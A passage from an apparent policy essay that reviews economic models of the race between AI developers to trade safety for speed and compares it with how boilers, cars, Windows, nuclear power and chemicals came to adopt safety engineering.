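Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety would benefit them. If all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the second team is and has to lower its own safety until the second team would no longer gain by undercutting it. When *e* is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. OpenAI's tests likewise got shorter as its lead narrowed.

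Both results have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take most of the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers that chance from 3% to about 1%. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity is low and capability matters little.

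All of this follows from subtracting safety from capability. Teams also choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival to decide how much safety to give up, but not to check whether the rival is keeping a promise.

### When safe companies survive

Companies can also copy whatever seems to work for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of companies that meet in pairs and race over many rounds. Each round brings some income, and the company that finishes first wins a large prize. A safe company pays for precautions every round. An unsafe one saves that money and works faster, by 50% in the main example, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If customers find out that it is unsafe, it also earns nothing that round. A company may always be safe, never be safe, or start out safe and then copy what its opponent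 did in the previous round. Over time, companies imitate the more successful ones.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe companies share the prize just as two safe ones would, but they reach it 1.5 times as fast. The pair is therefore better off working unsafely if the chance of a setback is below about 33%, the point where the risk cancels the gain in speed (1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1).

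Safe companies need a much higher risk than that to survive. A safe company gets half the prize against another safe company and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe company and half against another unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and it comes 1.5 times as fast, which multiplies the advantage to 4.5. Safe conduct therefore spreads only if an unsafe company has less than one chance in 4.5 of avoiding a setback, so the risk of a setback must be above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both companies would do better if both were safe, but companies drift towards unsafe work. This range widens when more than two companies race, because a single unsafe company is enough to beat all the rest.

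Safe companies do better in a long race, where the income from each round matters more than a distant prize. With the settings Han and colleagues use, and when unsafe work is never discovered, companies that are always safe win only if the risk of a setback is above about 64%. For companies that copy their opponent, the threshold is about 25%, because they fall behind an unsafe company only in the first round. If customers catch unsafe work half the time, companies that are always safe win even with no risk of a setback.

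The comparison between long and short races is useful, but I am wary of the paper's suggestion that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. The paper measures welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race and leaves everyone else out of the model, so a risk that benefits the companies may still be bad for the public.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it may be a stag hunt instead. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and prefers to race if it is not. The difference matters because neither side would then have a reason to break an agreement to hold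 back, as long as each trusts the other to keep it.

The post's model has two sides, and each can build a superintelligent AI or refrain. If both refrain, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds alone causes a disaster with probability *p*, which costs everyone *D*. Otherwise it wins *W*. On average it gets

(1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*

This is more than 0, the payoff from mutual restraint, only if

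*p* < *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, *D* is 9*W* and the boundary is *W*/(10*W*), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1%.

In this model, refraining is always worse than building when the other side is building. A disaster harms both sides equally, whoever causes it, so a side that refrains gives up its chance of winning without gaining any protection. The table shows both cases, with *W* set to 1, *D* to 9 and the harm from losing to a successful rival to 1. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

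| One side's average payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other refrains | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It refrains, the other builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma because each side should build regardless of what the other does, but at 20% it is a stag hunt because each side should match the other's choice.

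The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on both sides roughly agreeing on the risk. Suppose one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will build regardless, and the second will build too if it knows this. The less worried side can therefore start a race that the more worried side would have avoided.

Even when both sides put the risk at 20%, restraint is a side's better bet only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to refrain. At 12%, just past the boundary, that threshold rises to about 81%. So being in a stag hunt helps little if neither side can check what the other is doing, and the post also describes verification as the hard part.

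The values of *W* and *D* also depend on who is deciding. If winning would double a company's value and a disaster would destroy it, *D* equals *W* for its shareholders, and the boundary is 50%. A race that is a stag hunt for two countries could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for two companies, unless their managers also consider the risk to their own lives. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing in time to save them might value winning almost as much as they fear a disaster.

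The model also assumes that only the first AI can cause a disaster. If the second could cause one too, joining a race would add to the danger, and a side might do better to stay out even while its rival was building.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard instead of two sides that start level. Either can race by accepting less safety for better odds of winning. Racing improves those odds less when it is harder to predict which technology will work. A laggard counting on luck has less reason to accept less safety than one that could overtake through speed.

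### Launching at an expected loss

A company can rationally race even if it expects to lose money by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players that are each ready to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental work people can. Whoever launches first invests *I* and gets a product worth *V* if the system is safe, but both players lose *D* if it is not.

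Suppose that the investment *I* is $40 billion, the damage *D* is $1 trillion, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A player that launches a product worth $100 billion gets $80 billion on average, minus the $40 billion investment and $200 billion of expected damage, for a loss of $160 billion. The player would do better not to launch if its rival also held back. But if the rival would launch instead, the player would get nothing and still bear the $200 billion of expected damage, so it launches to limit its expected loss to $160 billion.

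The expected damage is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. With these numbers, a player prefers launching to being second whenever the product is worth more than $50 billion, but launching is profitable only above $300 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to $2 trillion, the region widens because launching is then profitable only above $550 billion, while players still prefer launching to being second above $50 billion.

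A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 85% and the rival's at 80%, launching first prevents $50 billion of expected damage. That exceeds the investment, so the player would launch even if the product were worth nothing. Tan cites statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as examples of this reasoning. The argument is sound if the player is right about its rival, but both players can believe they are the safer one.

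Sharing the product's value would help. In the example, the range disappears if the player that comes second receives about 45% of it. A large enough penalty for an unsafe launch would also work, but Tan puts it at up to 2*D*, or $2 trillion here, and nobody could collect it after a disaster that ended everything.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will launch if the player doesn't. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can preserve the peace. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, a sufficiently bad disaster could make mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that the players in their model haven't started racing, while those in his already have. But companies in a race can still slow down and see whether the others follow. Tan's model can't show whether the others would, because its players compare only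 going first with going second.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on which side of that cutoff the market is on.

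When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms move resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. The case for mergers covers only the danger from AGI and leaves out the higher prices that a merged company might charge.

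### Slowing down and watching the rival

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can change speed at any time and see what the other does. Each company's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's. A safety level rises steadily because of research that neither company pays for. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and generally more likely the further the company gets above the safety level.

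Suppose that progress at full speed raises a company's own profit by about 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances half as fast. If both companies slow to the pace of safety, each gives up half of the net 10%, or 5% a year. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up half of the whole 20%, or 10% a year. These two figures are the model's boundaries:

- If racing carries a risk equivalent to less than 5% a year, they race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study keeps them at the pace of safety.
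- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

The middle range works much like a stag hunt. In one numerical example from that range, if the leader slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival also slows, both do better than they would by racing.

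Pacing requires the leader to wait while the follower catches up at full speed, which companies may dislike. Both move at the pace of safety only after the follower has caught up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never waits. Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain, but no amount of progress in safety research rules out racing completely.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company builds a model and when its rival sees it. With a four-month delay, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos, a company could race in secret and gain a lead worth two months of full-speed progress before its rival reacted. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Above that range, pacing survives however long the delay is, and below it, pacing fails however short the delay is.

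Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased AI models. Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since the teams in their analysis are safest when they know nothing about one another. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can't respond if a rival breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond, and knowing what rivals are doing helps them deter broken promises. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is closer to their situation, at least until one developer is near a decisive lead.

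The benefit of a pause also depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger comes only from building a more advanced system, so a company that stops removes all further risk and keeps its profits. In the later model, a system that is already too advanced remains dangerous until safety research catches up. The second assumption fits theft or misuse of an existing system better, and it makes stopping late much less useful than stopping early.

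### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, tries to quantify the race. It covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have.

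A slower takeoff gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. It also keeps the companies at each dangerous level for longer, but in the main scenario the first effect is larger. The table compares racing with a rule that gives all three companies the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint value.

| | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
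|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures follow from a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Li Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The unrestricted common rule is close to a complete halt in research, and it looks attractive partly because the model leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner.

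In the model, a company accepts an extra month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added up) is enough, because impatience is the only reason to hurry. A racing company needs a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from impatience, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

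How much the contest matters depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company instead counts all the danger it creates but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only the last 39% of the gap. The two causes strengthen each other because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same prize.

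| Share of the gap that the contest explains | Chance of catastrophe at full speed: 75% | At full speed: 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

If AI is less dangerous than the main scenario assumes, companies' disregard for harm to others matters more, on average, than the contest between them. The method fails if the chance of catastrophe is below 12%, because impatience and disregard for others alone would make companies race faster than Li Gan assumed. It also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

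In this model, one company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, but much less than a rule for all three would. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. If the company cuts its research only to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, while the same limit on all three would lower it to 52%.

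The rivals slow down partly because of the size of the prize Li Gan assumed. With a smaller prize, they could speed up in response to a modest slowdown. Anyone who cites the 27% as the value of a voluntary pause should therefore add that it is uncertain whether rivals would slow down or speed up.

Making companies do more safety research has a similar limitation. If all companies had to put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, mostly by leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall to 54%, but the faster race would undo some of the benefit.

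If every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so the race would disappear. Each company's research would also advance all the others, which in the model makes each one account for the full danger of going faster. They would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

Real publication would fall well short of this. Companies could publish late or keep their best ideas private, and either would partly restore the race. Foreign developers could also use the findings, a possibility the model leaves out. Publication is therefore a weak practical proposal, but it shows that the companies race because each can keep an advantage to itself.

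### What the models take for granted

Some of these models can't be used to test whether safety slows a developer down, because they assume that it does. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, and if they didn't, every team would choose complete safety. Han and colleagues make unsafe companies faster, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make speed and safety compete for the same resources. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares how language models and people play a game, goes further by giving unsafe work a larger reward in every round, whatever the other company does. The only drawback of unsafe work is the risk of a later setback. Frequent unsafe play in such a game is weak evidence that the trade-off exists outside it.

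Reducing the delay caused by safety work wouldn't necessarily end the race. In the model by Han and colleagues, if unsafe companies were only 1% faster, safe conduct would still prevail in a short race only if the risk of a setback were above 67%, compared with 78% when they are 50% faster. A tiny advantage is worth nearly as much as a large one because the company that finishes first takes the whole prize. In a market where customers switch easily and a lead lasts a few months, finishing 1% later should matter much less.

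Other results don't require safety work to slow anyone down. The LessWrong post includes no safety work, only a choice between building and refraining. Tan's players ignore the size of a shared disaster because each expects the other to launch, and would do so even if testing were free. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research costs the companies nothing. They still give up profit by slowing down, but whether they race depends on how dangerous racing is, how soon each can see what the other is building and, in the middle range, what each expects the other to do.

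## How other industries came to adopt safety engineering

In the model by Han and colleagues, safe companies do better when customers can detect unsafe work. In practice, customers can rarely inspect a boiler or an operating system, so someone else usually has to detect the problems. In the industries below, insurers, rival firms, published tests and the law all helped spread safety engineering, meaning methods for finding and removing hazards before they cause harm.

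### Steam boilers

In the 1860s, an American steam boiler exploded about once every four days. The deadliest explosion, in April 1865, destroyed the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The captain had stopped at Vicksburg with a leaking boiler and settled for a quick patch. The government paid boats for each soldier they carried. A proper repair would have taken days, and rival boats were waiting to take the soldiers.

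Factory owners mostly regarded boiler explosions as acts of God. They assumed that their boilers would blow up and kill a worker or two, according to the company history of the insurer HSB. Some members of a discussion club in Hartford, Connecticut, thought an inspector could prevent explosions, and they proposed selling inspection and insurance together. The insurance would give owners a reason to accept the inspection, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect properly because it had to pay if the boiler exploded anyway. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB.

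An insurer could also learn things that no single owner could. If one boiler in 1,000 explodes each year, someone who owns one boiler will probably never see an explosion, but a company that insures 10,000 will see about ten a year and can compare them. According to Brennan's timeline in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford developed design standards in 1888 that the boiler makers' trade association later adopted. Insurance had therefore begun to change how manufacturers built boilers, with no law requiring it.

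But insurance protected only the owners who bought it. By a common estimate, North America had at least 10,000 boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910. The number of boilers was growing quickly, so the count is a poor measure of the risk from each one, but four decades of insurance had not solved the problem. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack hidden inside an overlapping seam, where an ordinary inspection would miss it. Boiler makers already knew how to avoid such seams by joining the plates edge to edge, but nobody required them to.

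Massachusetts acted after another explosion in 1906. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes how a five-person board drafted a short set of rules, which the state legislature endorsed. The rules included a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers. ASME produced a full boiler code in 1914, over the objections of some manufacturers and several railway managers. Other manufacturers had good reason to want the code, because states were starting to write their own rules and a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next.

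Explosions became rare over the following decades as states and cities adopted the code, even though engineers were using much higher pressures. Many states let insurance inspectors do the checks that the law required, so insurers still provided much of the expertise. The law also covered owners who would never have bought a policy.

### Ford's seat belts

In the early 1950s, many Americans thought they were safer being thrown from a car in a crash than staying inside. Researchers at Cornell University studied real accidents and found that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Carmakers were not convinced that this finding would sell seat belts. Nash Motors had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that drivers had used only about 1,000 of them.

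Ford promoted safety anyway with its 1956 models. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, gives the fullest account. Every car got stronger door latches and a steering wheel that would collapse slowly in a crash. Ford supplied optional belts and padding at cost, for $25 together. The company raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

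Ford's safety campaign lasted about four months. Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, and in late January 1956 Ford's management told its publicists to return to performance and styling. For years afterwards, carmakers repeated the lesson that "safety doesn't sell." The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a museum note on one of the advertisements, also reports that advertising safety that year did not increase car sales.

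Ronan argues that safety did sell. Ford's market share rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, a bad year for the whole industry. By Ford's count, 45% of buyers ordered the padding, while only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford's demand for belt buckles rose from 50 a month to 1,000 a day, and it could not keep its dealers supplied. Chevrolet had just restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own, which is enough to explain Chevrolet's lead without attributing it to Ford's seat belts.

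The evidence against "safety doesn't sell" is better than the evidence for it, but Ronan overstates the case. The study gives two figures for the share of buyers who ordered seat belts, one in seven and 11.2%, and by either figure the great majority did not want them at a few dollars each. Nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without its safety campaign. Ronan also estimates that the ten-year delay in adopting belts caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths, which assumes that nearly every driver would have had a belt and worn it.

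Competition briefly pushed the industry towards safety. General Motors (GM) had said it would not offer belts, but it changed its mind within a few months of Ford's launch. Amodei hopes AI developers will imitate each other in this way, but the imitation depended on Ford continuing its safety campaign. According to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, GM executives lobbied their former colleagues at Ford to drop the campaign because talk of crashes put people off cars in general.

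Buyers who wanted seat belts had no good way to choose one. Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956 and rejected 26, including some that carmakers offered as options. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Engineers and insurers had met in 1954 to start writing a standard, but the carmakers' association opposed it as premature, and the project ended.

### The 1966 law and crash-test ratings

Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee the following March. In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set safety standards for every new car. From 1968 all new passenger cars had to have seat belts. The rule applied to every carmaker, so none lost customers to a rival that left the belts out.

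As late as the early 1980s, only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt. States began requiring people to wear belts in 1984, and roughly nine in ten people in front seats now do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that belts saved about 330,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new standards had not reduced deaths because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Some drivers probably did, but later studies have mostly found a large net reduction in deaths.

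Legal standards set a minimum and give carmakers no reason to go beyond it. In 1978 NHTSA started a programme that crashed cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, five faster than in the legal test, and published the results. Shoppers could make little sense of the early figures, so the agency switched to a scale of one to five stars for the 1994 models. In real head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, drivers of cars with good scores were 20–25% less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor ones.

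European testers published their first safety ratings in February 1997. Carmakers complained that the test was too severe for any car to earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did so five months later. The Rover 100, a small car whose design dated from 1980, got one star. Its sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Rover would probably have dropped such an old model soon anyway, so this is only suggestive evidence that ratings affect sales. Their effect on design is clearer. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing the front corner of cars on the driver's side. Only three of the first 11 models did acceptably, and within a few years manufacturers had redesigned many others to pass.

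Some carmakers redesigned only the driver's side. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had all earned its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did as well. Companies improve what a published test measures, which is a reason for AI evaluators to keep some of their tests secret.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

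In 2001 two internet worms, Code Red and Nimda, infected hundreds of thousands of computers through flaws in Microsoft's web-server software. Gartner, a research firm that many corporate buyers follow, advised companies hit by both worms to look at alternatives, and a good one was available for free. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice* quotes his warning that if the company failed at this, people would not be willing or able to use the rest of its work.

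The next month Microsoft stopped developing its new server system. Cherry (2002) reported in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* that the halt would last one month, while staff took security training and began to review the Windows code. In July, Gates wrote that the work had taken nearly twice as long as planned and cost more than $100 million. Microsoft released the system in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003.

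Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain what Microsoft did next. The halt had squeezed into a few weeks work that should have been spread over the whole project, so the company built it into each stage:

1. When designing a product, engineers list what an attacker might want and how they might get it. This is called threat modelling.
2. While writing the code, they scan it with software that looks for common mistakes, and feed it malformed data to see what breaks.
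3. Once the product works, they review the code again, including old code from earlier versions.
4. Two to six months before the product is finished, a separate security team decides whether it is ready for customers.

Microsoft made this process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for nearly everything that connected to the internet or handled personal data. Games for very young children were exempt. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), a collection of staff memories, one employee recalls frequent criticism from product teams when the company started applying the process to all of them.

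The company's security team thought threat modelling was the most valuable step and saw much less value in hiring people to attack the finished product. Lipner and Howard write that if those attackers find many flaws, the earlier stages have failed, and the developers should go back to them instead of just fixing what the attackers found. An AI developer that relies on red-teaming a finished model has the same problem, but it has fewer proven methods to use earlier in development.

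Early results were good. Microsoft had issued 62 security bulletins (notices of flaws and their fixes) for Windows 2000, compared with 24 for Windows Server 2003, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. Bulletins for all its products fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004. These are the company's own counts, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it was too early for firm conclusions. The long review had also missed at least one serious flaw in Windows Server 2003, which the Blaster worm used to infect older versions of Windows in August 2003.

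### What happened to Microsoft's security later

In 2014 Microsoft broke up the separate group that had run its security programme and moved staff into the engineering divisions. Scott Charney, who led the group, insisted in *Looking Forward Trustworthy Computing* (2014) that the change was not a loss of focus and that he had designed it himself.

Nine years later, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the break-in preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and concluded that the company had "drifted away" from the principles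 in Gates's memo.

The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large cloud outage that year, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand and didn't prioritise automating the process. A separate error allowed a key for consumer accounts to open government ones. Other large cloud providers had controls that would have blocked or detected the attack. Microsoft didn't notice it, but the State Department did because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included detailed access logs.

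Microsoft was under less pressure from customers than it had been in 2002. Replacing a web server is fairly easy, but moving a government department's email, documents and logins to another company is much harder. Microsoft's market value passed $3 trillion in January 2024, six months after it disclosed the break-in. The board asked Microsoft to consider putting new features aside until it had substantially improved security, much as Microsoft had done in 2002. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security over any other priority, which was close to what Gates had written 22 years earlier.

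A company can adopt good safety engineering under pressure from its customers, then neglect it once those customers find it hard to leave. Any claim that the market has made a developer safe needs rechecking every few years.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for about a year, even for companies that had done nothing wrong. The political scientist Joseph Rees later titled his book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*.

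The electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each power station to watch the operators at work and grade the station. Some of the team's members come from other companies. The grades are not made public, but the chief executives hear how each other's stations have done at an annual meeting, so an executive whose station did badly has to face peers whose business it is endangering.

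Nuclear companies have financial reasons, as well as the fear of embarrassment, to care about safety. They own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good grades. Under federal law, if the damage from a major accident exceeds the responsible company's private insurance, all the others must contribute, currently up to about $166 million for each reactor they own. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how well the others train their operators.

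INPO can also call on the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a station, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to less than one. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO's share of the improvement is unknown. It helped that safety was mostly good for profit, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The economist Catherine Hausman studied reactors that regulated utilities had sold to more profit-driven companies, and found that the reactors produced more power with no sign of worse safety.

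Peer inspection failed badly at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the reactor shut by the end of December so that engineers could look for cracks, but the owner persuaded the agency to wait until February. When the engineers looked, they found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in the years it took to form. The delay gave the owner about six more weeks of operation, and the reactor then stayed shut for two years.

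Critics of regulation draw a different lesson from nuclear power. No American reactor begun after the Three Mile Island accident supplied power to customers until 2023. Orders had collapsed before the accident because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity, but stricter rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Existing plants became safer and more productive, but the industry almost stopped growing, and one result was that more people suffered from coal smoke.

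### Chemicals and the case against voluntary codes

The chemical industry was also blamed for one company's disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies, down from 30% in 1980, and King and Lenox report that few people distinguished one company from another. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes, finds that trade associations impose them only in industries the public distrusts.

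Responsible Care had over 100 recommended practices but no targets. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how much and how fast. Members assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association. When King and Lenox studied it, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

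In a 2000 study, King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Because some chemicals are much more harmful than others, they gave more weight to those with a lower legal threshold for reporting a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size and type.

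Companies with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to join, and King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster, so a company could apparently join and look responsible without changing much. Lenox made a stronger claim in a student newspaper article, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

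Dirty companies may differ from clean ones in ways that make them slow to improve whether or not they join a self-regulation program. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this in data on 3,278 plants. It did not find that membership reduced pollution either, and in some estimates members' plants became dirtier relative to others.

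But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. The results probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, while emissions mostly harm outsiders. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary code would do more to prevent outages and the theft of model weights than to stop customers from using a model to harm third parties.

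From 2005 members had to pay an outside auditor to certify them. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The change could still have had a small effect, but the result gives little reason to assume that an audit adds much when the standard being audited has no targets.

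The chemical industry's Responsible Care code did not measurably reduce pollution, but it may have helped the industry's share prices. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more damage than before to the value of the others, and that this damage shrank once the code existed. The code seems to have reassured investors. It could even have weakened the pressure on careful companies to police careless ones, since a rival's accident now hurt them less.

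INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster at one company, when a trade body wanted to protect the others. INPO sent inspectors and could bring in a regulator that had the power to close a plant, while Responsible Care relied on meetings and gentle pressure. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports King's view that effective programmes usually have impartial checks on members and a credible threat from government or campaigners. Nuclear power is also easier to organise because it has a few dozen operators, which rarely compete for the same customers. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

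### An experiment with inspections

Most of the evidence so far comes from history, where several things changed at once. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied something closer to a laboratory experiment. California's workplace safety agency randomly chooses some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection, so the inspected businesses should, on average, be as careful as the others. The researchers compared 409 inspected businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

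Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Inspected businesses were no more likely to close, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales. They estimated that an average inspection prevented about $355,000 of injury costs over five years.

The study found no detectable loss, but a study of this size could miss a small fall in sales. The inspectors also knew what to look for, such as missing guards on a saw, whereas nobody has a comparable checklist for a frontier AI model. And the injuries in the study were common enough to count, unlike catastrophes. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that enforcement must noticeably slow a business down. Many of these companies could evidently have prevented injuries cheaply but had not done so.

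### When market pressure worked

Buyers, insurers and fellow companies did much to get safety engineering adopted in some of these cases and very little in others. The table lists five conditions that seem to explain the difference.

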